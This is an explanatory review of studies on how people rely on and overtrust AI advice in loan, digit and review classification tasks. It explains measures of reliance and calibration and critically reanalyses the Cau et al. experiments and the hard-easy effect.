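# Human overconfidence when deciding with AI suggestions and explanations

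## How a decision with AI advice works and how trust, reliance and confidence are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Banks use it for loan applications, employers for hiring, hospitals for diagnosis and courts for bail. The person has the final say because models make mistakes, and someone who could spot and overrule those mistakes would be right more often than the model alone. In practice, people often don't achieve this improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which a person and an AI together did worse than the AI alone.

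People who decide with AI advice follow some wrong predictions and reject some right ones. They also tend to be more confident in their decisions than their accuracy warrants, which psychologists call overconfidence. In two experiments that Cau, Hauptmann, Spano and Tintarev published in 2023, participants were usually overconfident even though they decided mainly from the case itself, so the AI's authority may not be what makes people overconfident. "Trusting the AI too much" can mean an attitude, a habit of agreeing with the AI or a count of errors. These need separate terms because one person can score high on one and low on another.

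### One loan application on screen

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, built an interface that includes all the parts of a decision with AI advice. Users accept or reject loan requests from a public dataset of 614. The AI is a random forest, a model that pools the votes of simple decision trees, in this case 100.

The instance, or case to be decided, consists of eleven attributes of the applicant and the loan. For example, an applicant might earn 4,000 a month, ask for 150,000 over thirty years and have a poor credit history. The AI's prediction, such as "reject", appears next to these data with two percentages that are easy to confuse. One is the AI's confidence in its prediction for this applicant, which changes from one applicant to the next. The other is the accuracy of the model as a whole. Cau and Spano's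 forest was right on about 83% of the loan requests they had held back from its training.

The screen may also show an explanation in one of several styles. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. Cau and Spano pick the three applications in the training data closest to the current one, show the AI's prediction for each and highlight the values that differ. For the invented applicant, these might be two rejected applicants with nearly the same income and loan, and an accepted applicant with a clean credit history. Researchers call this style inductive because the user has to infer the rule from the cases.

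A highlighting explanation marks the parts of the input that drove the prediction. For loan data, it shows coloured bars, purple for rejection and green for acceptance. The bar lengths come from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each attribute. Here, credit history might have a long purple bar and income a short green one. The user reasons backwards from the prediction to its likely cause, a process called abduction.

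A rule explanation is deductive because it gives a rule that the user only has to apply, such as "if the credit history is poor and the loan exceeds 140,000, the application is rejected." A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the case that would have received a different prediction, such as "with a loan of 110,000, the AI would have accepted this applicant."

These explanations all describe the model without checking whether it is right. Cau and Spano print a "precision" beside each rule and aim for at least 95%, which means that the model gives the same output in at least 95% of the cases that fit the rule. A model can be that consistent and still be wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation adds no information beyond the instance and the prediction, so a perfectly rational user who had absorbed both would make the same decision without it. Real users don't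 absorb everything on a screen, so an explanation can help them, but it can just as well persuade them of something false.

Finally, the user decides. In a one-step workflow, the user sees the prediction from the start. In a two-step workflow, the user first answers alone, then sees the prediction and may revise. The two-step version follows the judge-advisor framework, which psychologists devised to study how a "judge" uses another person's advice (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). It has become the standard in the laboratory. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers learn what the user would have answered unaided. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) object that many decisions outside the laboratory include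 no such unaided answer, and that people who commit to a first guess may stay anchored to it.

### Trust as attitude, reliance as behaviour

Trust is a person's feeling or belief about a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about the system as a whole. Reliance is whether the person follows or rejects a particular prediction.

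Trust and reliance often go together, but Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A loan officer who is short of time may accept predictions she distrusts. Her colleague may trust the AI and still overrule it on a large loan, because he would be held responsible for a loss or because he feels sure of his own judgment. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reported trust and reliance as separate measures. A rise in a trust score is poor evidence that people will follow more advice, and even weaker evidence that they will follow the right advice.

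*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what acceptance rate would show the right amount of reliance. They compare whether the user followed the AI's advice with whether that advice was correct, which requires a known correct answer. For the loan requests, this is the outcome recorded in the dataset. Where there is no known correct answer, as with moral advice, the measures below would have to be changed.

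### A hundred decisions

In a hypothetical set of 100 yes/no decisions, the AI is right in 80. The user follows 72 of the 80 correct predictions and 14 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80) | 72, decision right | 8, decision wrong |
| AI wrong (20) | 14, decision wrong | 6, decision right |

Following a wrong prediction is over-reliance and rejecting a right one is under-reliance, in the plain definition that *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives. As rates:

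- over-reliance = wrong predictions followed ÷ all wrong predictions = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%
- under-reliance = right predictions rejected ÷ all right predictions = 8 ÷ 80 = 10%
- agreement = predictions followed ÷ all predictions = 86 ÷ 100 = 86%
- final accuracy = (right predictions followed + wrong predictions rejected) ÷ all decisions = 78 ÷ 100 = 78%

The last formula works because the question has only two answers, so a user who rejects a wrong prediction necessarily chooses the right answer. With more options, a user can reject a wrong prediction and still choose a wrong answer.

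The AI alone would have scored 80%. The user overruled it 14 times, correcting 6 of its mistakes but changing 8 of its correct predictions to wrong ones, for a net loss of two correct answers. In a yes/no task, the person improves on the AI's score only if more than half of the overrulings are right.

An agreement of 86% reveals none of this. With the same 86 predictions followed, the best possible user would have accepted all 80 right ones and rejected 14 of the wrong ones, for a final accuracy of 94%. The worst would have accepted all 20 wrong ones and wasted all 14 rejections on right ones, which gives 66%. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the general range. Where agreement is at least as high as the AI's accuracy, as it is here, final accuracy can lie anywhere between

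agreement + AI accuracy − 100%

and

100% + AI accuracy − agreement.

In one example, a person agrees 70% of the time with an AI that is 70% accurate. Even though the two rates match, anywhere from 40% to 100% of the person's final decisions can be correct.

The important measure is whether the user agrees with the AI more often when it is right. A user who followed 86% of the predictions without any sense of which were right could expect a final accuracy of 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20, or about 72%. The user in the example reached 78% by following 90% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. This user had some ability to tell them apart, but not enough for the 14 interventions to improve on the AI's own accuracy of 80%.

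### What a first answer adds

Another weakness of agreement as a measure is that the user may have reached the AI's answer independently. Suppose the same user had worked in two steps, first answering the 100 cases unaided and getting 70 right, then seeing the AI's predictions. The user's first answer matched the AI's in 70 cases, and both were right in 60 of these. In the other 30, the AI was right in 20 and the user in 10. After seeing the predictions, the user switched 16 times, 12 times to a right answer and 4 times to a wrong one. The final table is the same as the one above, but more measures are now available.

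The switch fraction is the number of switches to the AI's answer divided by the number of initial disagreements, here 16 ÷ 30, or 53%. Like agreement, it doesn't depend on who was right. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the AI's answer when the AI was right, here in 12 of 20 disagreements. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept their own answer when it was right, here in 6 of 10 disagreements. Both are 60% in this example.

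Taking the user's first answers into account also changes the measure of over-reliance. Of the 14 wrong predictions that the user followed, 10 matched a mistake the user had already made alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) argues that reliance cannot be inferred from such cases, and counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one as over-reliance. Dividing the 4 such switches by the 10 cases in which the user was first right and the AI wrong gives an over-reliance of 40%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides them by all 30 disagreements, which gives 13%. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as 70%, 40% or 13% over-reliance, so readers need to check the denominators before comparing studies.

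Where the answer is a number and not a yes or no, researchers use the weight of advice, in the form that *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a person plans to lend 100,000, the AI suggests 140,000, and the person settles on 110,000. They moved 10,000 of the 40,000 between their first answer and the advice, so their weight of advice is 10,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.25. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and one means they adopted it fully. The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first answer.

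Guo and colleagues think it is a mistake to start by sorting cases by whether the AI turned out right. The hundred decisions support their view, because the same table can suggest both under-reliance and over-reliance. The user did worse than the AI and would have improved by following it every time, which looks like under-reliance. Yet 14 of the 22 errors came from following wrong predictions, which is over-reliance by the usual definition.

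Their alternative considers only disagreements and compares the user's rate of siding with the AI to that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. If the loan data contained enough to settle all 30 disagreements, the rational decision-maker would side with the AI in 20 and make 90 right decisions. The 10 mistakes that the user and the AI share would remain. The user sided with the AI in only 16 disagreements. If those had been the best 16 to choose, the user would have made 86 right decisions. The user actually made 78, which is 12 fewer than the rational decision-maker. Four of those 12 were lost by following the AI too seldom and eight by following it in the wrong cases. If instead nothing on the screen helped to show when the AI was right, the rational decision-maker would side with it in all 30.

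The split matters for interface design. Guo and colleagues suggest that a user who misjudges how accurate the AI is may need to see its accuracy, while a user who follows it in the wrong cases may need a reason to think harder, or a better display. Their method is harder to apply than counting right and wrong answers, because someone has to work out what the rational decision-maker could have known.

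### Confidence and calibration

Self-confidence is how sure the user is of the decision they just made. If the user gives it as a percentage, a researcher can compare it with how often the user is right. With two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so it makes sense for the scale to run from 50% to 100%. A rating of 6 out of 7 is harder to use, because the researcher has to decide what percentage a 6 stands for before making the same comparison.

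Calibration is the match between the two. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, gives the standard illustration: a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgements is correct in about 70% of them. The simplest measure of a mismatch is

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy.

If the user in the example reports 90% confidence on average, their overconfidence is 90 − 78 = 12 points. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* calls this difference the Bias Index; negative values mean underconfidence. The index doesn't show why the user was overconfident. They may have been too sure of their own reading of the applicant's data, or they may have adopted the AI's certainty. Finding out which requires an experiment that varies what the user sees.

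Averages also let overconfidence on some decisions cancel underconfidence on others. The expected calibration error prevents this by grouping decisions with similar confidence, taking the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, doesn't require groups. It takes the difference between the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, then squares it and averages over all decisions. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most.

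Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. One way to compute it is to take the squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and average that over all decisions. Here are three invented users who all get 78 of 100 decisions right:

| User | Stated confidence and share right | Overconfidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Resolution |
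|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 (78% right) | 12 points | 12 points | 0.186 | 0 |
| B | 100% on 50 (96% right), 80% on 50 (60% right) | 12 points | 12 points | 0.160 | 0.032 |
| C | 100% on 50 (78% right), 56% on 50 (78% right) | 0 | 22 points | 0.220 | 0 |

A and B are equally overconfident, but B is less confident where mistakes are more common. A bank that sent the half of B's decisions with lower confidence for a second opinion would catch 20 of the 22 mistakes. A's confidence would not help the bank find the mistakes. C is not overconfident on average but has the worst Brier score, because C is far too confident half the time and not nearly confident enough the other half. The Brier score equals the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the groups, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. For B that is 0.0208 − 0.0324 +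 0.1716 = 0.1600.

The same arithmetic applies to the AI's confidence, but designers sometimes display a number that doesn't measure how often the AI is right. Cau and Spano derived their score from the model's uncertainty and rescaled it to run from 0 to 100, and the low values in their loan task ranged from 9% to 43%. If a model were right only 9% of the time in a yes/no task, the opposite answer would be right 91% of the time. Such a score can rank cases from doubtful to clear, but a user who reads it as a probability will misjudge the AI.

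Moore and Healy (2008) separated three meanings of overconfidence in *The trouble with overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when the user believes that 90 of the 100 decisions were right but only 78 were. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju measure it in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) as the estimated number correct minus the actual number. Overplacement is thinking that one did better than other people. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's belief is accurate. In Moore and Healy's example, people are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above 5.

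Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks while believing they are worse than others, and that on easy tasks they underestimate their performance while believing they are better than others. A finding of overconfidence on hard cases is therefore not evidence that those users think they are better than their colleagues, and it may not apply to easy cases.

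Overestimation and overprecision are difficult to separate in single yes/no decisions. If a user is 90% sure of each answer but right on 78% of them, the 12-point gap can be described as overrating their performance (overestimation) or as holding each belief too firmly (overprecision). To separate the two, a researcher has to ask a further question, such as how many of 100 answers the user expects to have got right, and within what range.

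## The digit and review experiments: confident users who decide from the instance

*Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with tasks that need no training. In the first, 659 people said which digit a handwritten image showed. In the second, 665 people read an online review and said whether its verdict was good, average or bad. Each person made one decision, with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start, and most also saw an explanation.

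Participants then answered "very confident" or "not very confident" to one question about their own decision and another about the AI's. They also ranked the instance, the prediction and the explanation by how much each had helped. People who had seen no explanation skipped the question about the AI, and the researchers excluded them from the ranking analysis. The researchers recruited about 900 people for each experiment through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and dropped everyone who failed either of two attention checks.

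### Twenty-four digits and twenty-four reviews

Cau and colleagues varied how hard the instance was for people, how uncertain the AI was, whether the AI was right, and which explanation the user saw.

They took the first of these, which they call user uncertainty, from a pilot study. For each task, 30 people classified 70 preselected instances. An image counted as hard if at most 40% of people classified it correctly, and a review if at most 37% did. Some of the hard digits lack a stroke, and others could be either of two digits, such as a 4 that might be a 9. The researchers found no comparable sign of difficulty in reviews. They tried two standard readability formulas, but these picked out long sentences that readers classified without trouble.

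The right answer for a review comes from the star rating its writer gave. One or two stars count as bad, three as average, and four or five as good. A reader can understand every word of a review and still get it wrong, for example when the writer praised the place but gave it three stars.

To measure the AI's uncertainty, the researchers ran each neural network 100 times on the same instance, each time with a random quarter of the units in some layers switched off. The prediction counted as certain if the 100 answers agreed and uncertain if they scattered. Users saw no number or label for the uncertainty, so they could only guess it from the prediction and the explanation.

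Half of the predictions shown to participants were wrong, although the digit model is right on about 99% of test images and the review model on about 78% of test reviews. Each participant made only one decision, so they could not learn how often the AI failed.

The experiments used three of the explanation styles from the loan example. Example-based explanations showed the three most similar instances from the training data, all from the class that the AI had predicted. If the AI misread a 7 as a 1, the user would see three 1s that resembled the 7. Highlighting explanations put a heatmap over the digit, or colour behind the words in the review that most influenced the prediction. Rationale explanations gave a short caption for a digit, such as "it is represented as a straight line". For a review, they listed ten words for each of the three verdicts, with weights for and against. In the review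 experiment, the highlighting and rationale styles differed mainly in layout, because both took their words from LIME, a method that changes the text slightly many times and records how the prediction changes.

Each experiment used 24 instances, one for each combination of difficulty, AI uncertainty, AI correctness and explanation style. About 20 people saw each instance with its explanation. No digit was shown with highlighting to some people and with examples to others. If an unusual 7 misled nearly everyone, its effect would appear in the analysis as an effect of the explanation shown with it. People without an explanation saw instances from all 24, so comparisons with them have a milder form of the same problem. This problem weakens every result about explanation styles, but the paper's limitations section omits it.

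### Very confident and often wrong

Most participants were very confident on easy instances. On hard instances, which most of the pilot group had got wrong, confidence fell by 19 percentage points for digits and by only 1 point for reviews.

| | Digits | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Very confident" on easy instances | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| "Very confident" on hard instances | 65.5% | 86.0% |
| "Not very confident" on hard instances | 34.5% | 14.0% |
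| Very confident on a hard instance, and wrong | 92 of 215 (43%) | 211 of 284 (74%) |

Cau and colleagues give the last figure for reviews as "about 72%", but 211 of 284 is 74%. The other 73 confident readers, or 26%, were right. Random guesses among the three verdicts would be right a third of the time, so confident readers did worse than chance on the hard reviews. On the hard digits, 57% of confident users were right, compared with 10% for random guesses among ten digits.

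"Very confident" isn't a percentage, so we can't calculate exactly how overconfident these users were. If they meant that they were at least 80% sure, they were overconfident by at least 54 points on hard reviews and 23 points on hard digits. The exact percentage matters little for the reviews, because nobody would call themselves very confident if they thought they had a 26% chance of being right.

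Deference to the AI can't explain most of these mistakes. Of the 211 confident readers who were wrong, 45% (about 95 people) saw a correct prediction and rejected it. The other 55% saw a wrong prediction, which may have encouraged some of them, but this is close to the even split the design would produce if the advice had no influence.

Cau and colleagues also argue that if confident users give different answers to the same instance, at most one group can be right and the others must be too sure. This argument is sound, and because it doesn't depend on the star ratings, it would hold even for a review whose writer clicked the wrong star. However, the paper doesn't count such disagreements. It counts confident users' wrong answers instead, and that count depends on the ratings.

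### Instance first, and the AI's uncertainty unnoticed

Participants ranked the instance first in both experiments, whether it was easy or hard and whether the AI was right or wrong. With digits, the AI's prediction came second when it was right, and the explanation came second when the prediction was wrong. When the researchers split the digit data by difficulty instead, they found no reliable difference between prediction and explanation. With reviews, the explanation came second and the prediction third in every split.

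The paper's discussion presents these rankings as its first evidence of overconfidence, arguing that people relied on their own reading even where it was likely to fail. That inference is weak because a perfectly calibrated person would also rank the instance first. There is nothing to classify without it, and a heatmap makes sense only in relation to the image.

Users also gave their rankings after making their decisions. A user who has just rejected the AI's prediction is unlikely to report that it helped, so the change in second place for digits may only reflect who had followed the AI. Cau and colleagues also write that users of the digit interface used the AI's suggestion to confirm their initial judgment or to change their minds, but they couldn't observe anyone changing their mind because they didn't ask for users' answers before showing the prediction.

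When asked about the AI's confidence, participants called it "not very confident" for only 22.2% of its uncertain digit predictions, compared with 15.7% of its certain ones. For reviews, the figures were 21.7% and 14.2%. This difference of about seven points means that participants could tell very little from the predictions and explanations about when the AI was unsure. They judged about 85% of the certain predictions correctly, but mostly because "very confident" was their usual answer.

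### Who agreed with the AI, and who was right

Cau and colleagues analysed agreement and accuracy with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay fixed. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The paper reports its effects as log-odds coefficients. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, which is easier to read. If half of the users agree with the AI, the odds are 1 to 1, and an odds ratio of 4 raises them to 4 to 1, or 80% agreement.

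Users were more likely to decide correctly when the instance was easy and when the prediction was correct. For digits, an easy instance multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 10.8 (log-odds 2.379), and a correct prediction multiplied them by 7.9 (2.073). For reviews, the odds ratios were 4.3 and 4.0.

In the digit task, the odds that people agreed with the AI were 14.7 times as high when its prediction was right as when it was wrong. Some of this difference must come from people and the AI independently reading the same digit correctly. In the review task, the odds ratio was 0.97 (p = .853), so readers were about as likely to agree with a wrong prediction as with a right one.

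Right predictions went with better decisions about reviews, which can happen even if readers can't recognise when a prediction is right. Suppose readers follow 60% of predictions, whether right or wrong. When the prediction is right, 60% of their decisions are right. When it is wrong, they reject it 40% of the time and must choose between the two remaining verdicts, only one of which is correct. If they guess, 20% of their decisions on wrong predictions are right. Accuracy is therefore three times as high when the prediction is right, even though nobody has judged the advice.

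The average may also combine two opposite effects. On easy reviews, sensible readers would agree with right predictions and reject wrong ones. On hard reviews, the same misleading praise could lead both the reader and the AI to the wrong answer, so readers would agree with the AI more when it was wrong. The regression has no term for the interaction between difficulty and whether the AI was right, so the two effects would cancel out. Readers followed the AI somewhat more on easy reviews than on hard ones, with an odds ratio of 1.8. The researchers had expected the reverse, because people who find a case difficult have more reason to take advice. With digits, difficulty made no reliable difference to agreement.

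### Were examples the most persuasive explanation?

According to the paper's abstract, example-based explanations led to over-reliance in both tasks and were the most persuasive style, even when the AI was wrong, but the coefficients support a narrower claim. The odds ratios here compare agreement under each style with agreement with no explanation, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

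| Explanation | Digits, AI certain | Digits, AI uncertain | Reviews, AI certain | Reviews, AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 3.8* | 3.7* | 1.1 | 2.8* |
| Highlighting | 0.29* | 5.3* | 0.41* | 5.1* |
| Rationale | 0.98 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 2.7* |

When the AI was uncertain, highlighting had a larger coefficient than examples in both tasks (1.66 against 1.30 in log-odds for digits, and 1.62 against 1.04 for reviews). The paper reports no significant difference between the two in these conditions. If half of the users would have agreed with the AI without an explanation, about 84% would have agreed when shown highlighting in either task, compared with 79% for digits and 74% for reviews when shown examples.

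Examples were the most persuasive style of explanation only when the AI was certain about a digit. When it was certain about a review, they made almost no difference compared with no explanation. Examples still had a more consistent effect than highlighting, raising agreement in three of the four conditions and not lowering it in the fourth. Highlighting raised agreement when the AI was uncertain and lowered it when the AI was certain.

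In the paper's strangest result, highlighting apparently made people reject the AI's certain predictions and accept its uncertain ones. Cau and colleagues acknowledge that interface designers would not expect this, and they call for more research. One possible reason is that a heatmap shows which parts of the input the model relied on, and these may look odd to a user even when the prediction is sound. A more mundane possibility is that the effect comes from the particular instances used. Four digits had highlighting and a certain prediction, and two of those predictions were wrong. If those two mistakes were easy to see, agreement would have dropped whichever explanation was shown. The reviews show the same reversal, which makes coincidence somewhat less likely, but they also had only four instances in that condition.

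Persuasion becomes over-reliance only if users follow wrong predictions, and the regression for agreement doesn't test whether any explanation style works differently on right and wrong predictions. The direct evidence comes from users' accuracy on digits. When the AI was certain, examples cut the odds of a right decision to 0.22 times the odds without an explanation, and rationales cut them to 0.31 times. Highlighting made no significant difference. When the AI was certain but wrong, the odds with examples were 0.12 times those without an explanation and 0.03 times those with highlighting.

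These effects are enormous, and they have a plausible mechanism. Three neat 1s beside a badly written 7 could persuade someone to read it as a 1. But the last comparison is between two digits shown with examples and two other digits shown with highlighting. It also concerns a rare event, since the digit model is wrong about one time in a hundred and is certain in only some of those cases. For reviews, explanation style had no significant effect on accuracy. The claim of over-reliance therefore rests on agreement with the AI for the reviews and on a handful of images for the digits.

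Participants who saw explanations took longer. For digits, the median completion time was 75 seconds without an explanation and about 190 seconds with one. For reviews, it was 83 seconds without an explanation and 215 to 230 seconds with one. Part of the difference may come from the extra questions that participants with explanations answered, because Prolific recorded the time for the whole session.

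### The hard-easy effect

The researchers concluded that users are generally overconfident about their decisions, but most of their evidence comes from instances they chose because people get them wrong. Psychologists have long disagreed about this kind of evidence.

In the classic experiments, people answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence exceeded their accuracy on sets of questions where fewer than about 75% of answers were right, and fell below it on easier sets. This is called the hard-easy effect, and Moore and Healy's finding that people overestimate themselves on difficult tasks is a version of it.

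Many psychologists took it as a sign of biased thinking. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that random error could produce it instead. In their model, people have well-calibrated judgments but report them imprecisely. Suppose someone is guessing and knows it, so her true confidence is 50%. If she says 50% half the time and 60% the other half, she averages 55% and looks 5 points overconfident. Her errors can't cancel out, because the scale doesn't go below 50%. At the other end, someone who is certain and right can only err downwards. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* makes the more general point that when people estimate their performance imperfectly, a very bad performance leaves more room to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

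Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, added another statistical cause. The usual analysis uses accuracy twice, first to define how hard a set of questions is and then to calculate overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence. A group that would normally score 75% but happens to score 70% will appear both to have had harder questions and to be 5 points more overconfident. Cau and colleagues avoided this problem because one group of people determined which instances were hard and another group stated their confidence.

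They did not avoid the selection problem. Imagine 100 reviews that all sound favourable. Readers call each one good with 75% confidence, and 75 of the writers did give four or five stars, so the readers are perfectly calibrated. The other 25 writers gave three stars. If a researcher runs a pilot and keeps only the reviews that people got wrong, these 25 remain. New readers will again be 75% confident but wrong every time, so they will appear overconfident by 75 points even though their judgment is unbiased. On the other 75 reviews, the same readers would be underconfident by 25 points.

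Juslin and colleagues tested this idea on published results, comparing 95 sets of questions that researchers had picked by hand or by an unstated method with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined population, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points in the first group and 1 point in the second. Among hard sets with the same accuracy of 65%, overconfidence was still 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. They then took 17 random sets from their own laboratory and corrected for careless use of the scale and for the double use of accuracy. The hard-easy effect shrank to about a third of its size and was no longer statistically significant.

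The review experiment closely resembles the general-knowledge studies, where people were equally confident on selected and random questions because they had no way to spot a misleading one. In the review experiment, 87% of readers were very confident on easy reviews and 86% on hard ones. Readers can't see that a cheerful review came with three stars. A missing stroke in a digit is visible, and confidence dropped from 85% on easy digits to 66% on hard ones. Cau and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to stronger overconfidence about text, but it could equally be that people can see when a digit is hard to classify and can't see this for a review.

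Some researchers dispute that overconfidence is an artefact. Harvey (1997) concluded that some of it remains after researchers correct the selection of questions, and objected that those who blame random error seem to mean something different by "overconfidence". *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000), a critique of Erev and colleagues, takes up the same dispute. Juslin and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions and warn that errors may accumulate when corrections are combined. However, Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the mathematical conditions for the hard-easy effect and found that judges of every type show it in almost all cases, so observing it does little to distinguish biased judges from unbiased ones.

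Two other features of the design make the size of any bias hard to establish. The confidence question had only two answers, so a user who would be 95% sure of an easy digit and 70% sure of a hard one could choose "very confident" for either, which would hide the difference. Each person also made only one decision, and one confident mistake doesn't show poor calibration, since someone who is right 90% of the time when very confident is still wrong the other 10%. The results combine many people's responses to a few difficult instances, so they can't show that the typical user is overconfident.

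The experiments still show that on some instances most people are confident and wrong, and that seeing a correct prediction helps few of them. The remedy depends on whether the cause is a bias or the choice of instances. If users are biased, an interface should make them less confident in general. If the problem comes from a minority of misleading cases, the interface should instead flag the cases that people tend to get wrong, because lowering everyone's confidence would make users too doubtful about the ordinary ones. Cau and colleagues lean towards the second remedy when they call for models that predict how hard an instance is for people. They say that no such model exists yet, and that one user's confidence is no substitute for it.

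### What the researchers advise designers to do

In real use, an interface can't determine whether a prediction is right or how hard the instance is for people, but it can compute how uncertain the AI is. Cau and colleagues therefore recommend that interfaces show this uncertainty. Their experiments didn't test the recommendation, since no participant was shown the uncertainty, but they support it indirectly because people failed to notice the uncertainty when they had to infer it.

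Their second, more unusual recommendation is to choose explanations that influence how often users agree with the AI. Developers would first measure the model's accuracy on test instances when it is certain and when it is uncertain. The interface should then persuade users to follow the AI where accuracy is high and make them more critical where it is low. When the model is certain about an image, designers would show examples or no explanation to raise agreement, and highlighting to lower it. When it is uncertain, they would show examples or highlighting to raise agreement, and no explanation to lower it.

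This advice treats explanations as a way to steer users, whether or not they help anyone understand the prediction. The researchers acknowledge that examples will mislead people when the AI is certain but wrong, and say this won't happen often with an accurate model. Yet these are the cases in which a human check is worth having. If the AI is reliable enough when certain to justify persuading users to agree, it isn't clear why users are deciding at all. The advice also relies on the reversal with highlighting, which the researchers say they cannot explain, and on comparisons between explanation styles that were never shown for the same instance.

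People can read digits and reviews without an AI, and Cau and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have seemed too easy to need one, which could itself explain the overconfidence. They expect that harder decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment, might produce different results. Members of the group have since studied stock trading, in *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations*, and the loan requests that Cau and Spano used. In these tasks, people are much less likely to be able to decide from a glance at the instance.

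## How much weight the instance gets against the AI's advice

People ranked the instance first when they classified digits and reviews. Loan requests and share prices are a harder test, because the AI's advice may be more useful than people's own reading of them.

A ranking also shows only what people believe influenced them. Researchers can check those beliefs by comparing the ranking with the predictions people followed.

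### Eight loan requests

For the loan study, Cau and Spano recruited 288 people on Prolific and divided them evenly among six versions of the interface. One version showed only the applicant's data. A second added the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four each added to this one style of explanation: examples, highlighting, rules or counterfactuals. Participants had little experience of loan approval, rating it 1.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 5.

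Everyone practised on eight loan requests and learned the right answer after each one. They then decided eight more without feedback, earning 12 pence for each right answer. They rated how difficult each decision was, and those who saw explanations also ranked the importance of the loan's attributes, the AI information (prediction, confidence and accuracy together) and the explanation.

The interface gave the AI's accuracy as 83%, which was correct for the model overall. Cau and Spano chose the requests so that it was right in only five of the eight in each session, or 62.5%, to see whether people would rely on the AI too much. Practice with the AI gave participants little reason to doubt the stated figure, because an AI with 83% accuracy would get five or fewer out of eight right about one time in seven.

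The 240 people who saw the AI's predictions followed them at these rates:

| AI confidence | Prediction | AI right or wrong | Followed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accept | Right | 90.4% |
| High | Reject | Right | 85.4% |
| High | Accept | Wrong | 85.4% |
| High | Reject | Wrong | 72.9% |
| Low | Accept | Wrong | 72.1% |
| Low | Accept | Right | 71.2% |
| Low | Accept | Right | 56.2% |
| Low | Reject | Right | 44.2% |

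The confidence scores were misleading for these eight requests. Two of the four high-confidence predictions were right, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. On average, people followed 69% of the right predictions and 77% of the wrong ones. Their final decisions were right 52% of the time, but would have been right 62.5% of the time if they had accepted every prediction.

Users overruled the AI in 28% of decisions and were right in only 31% of those cases. Overruling it at random would have been right 37.5% of the time. So they gave their own reading of the application more weight than it deserved, even though they also followed most of the AI's wrong predictions.

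### The loan rankings against the loan decisions

Participants ranked the loan's attributes first whether the AI's confidence was high or low. When confidence was high, they ranked the AI information second and the explanation third. When it was low, those two tied for second.

People who scored high and low on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, both ranked the explanation second and the AI information third. Cau and Spano had predicted that only high scorers would rank the explanation above the AI information. The two groups also didn't differ in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task.

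These two sets of results are hard to reconcile. If the AI information ranked above the explanation for half of the requests and tied with it for the other half, it should have ranked higher overall. Yet the explanation ranked higher in both need-for-cognition groups, which together include all participants. The paper doesn't mention this conflict. The loan's attributes ranked first in every analysis, but it is unclear whether the AI information or the explanation ranked second.

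However participants ranked the AI information, their behaviour varied greatly with it. High AI confidence multiplied the odds of following the prediction by about 3.4 (log-odds 1.22), which matches the finding that participants followed 61% of low-confidence predictions and 84% of high-confidence ones. But they didn't credit the confidence score with this difference, as they ranked the prediction highest of the three pieces of AI information for the high-confidence requests, above both the confidence score and the overall accuracy.

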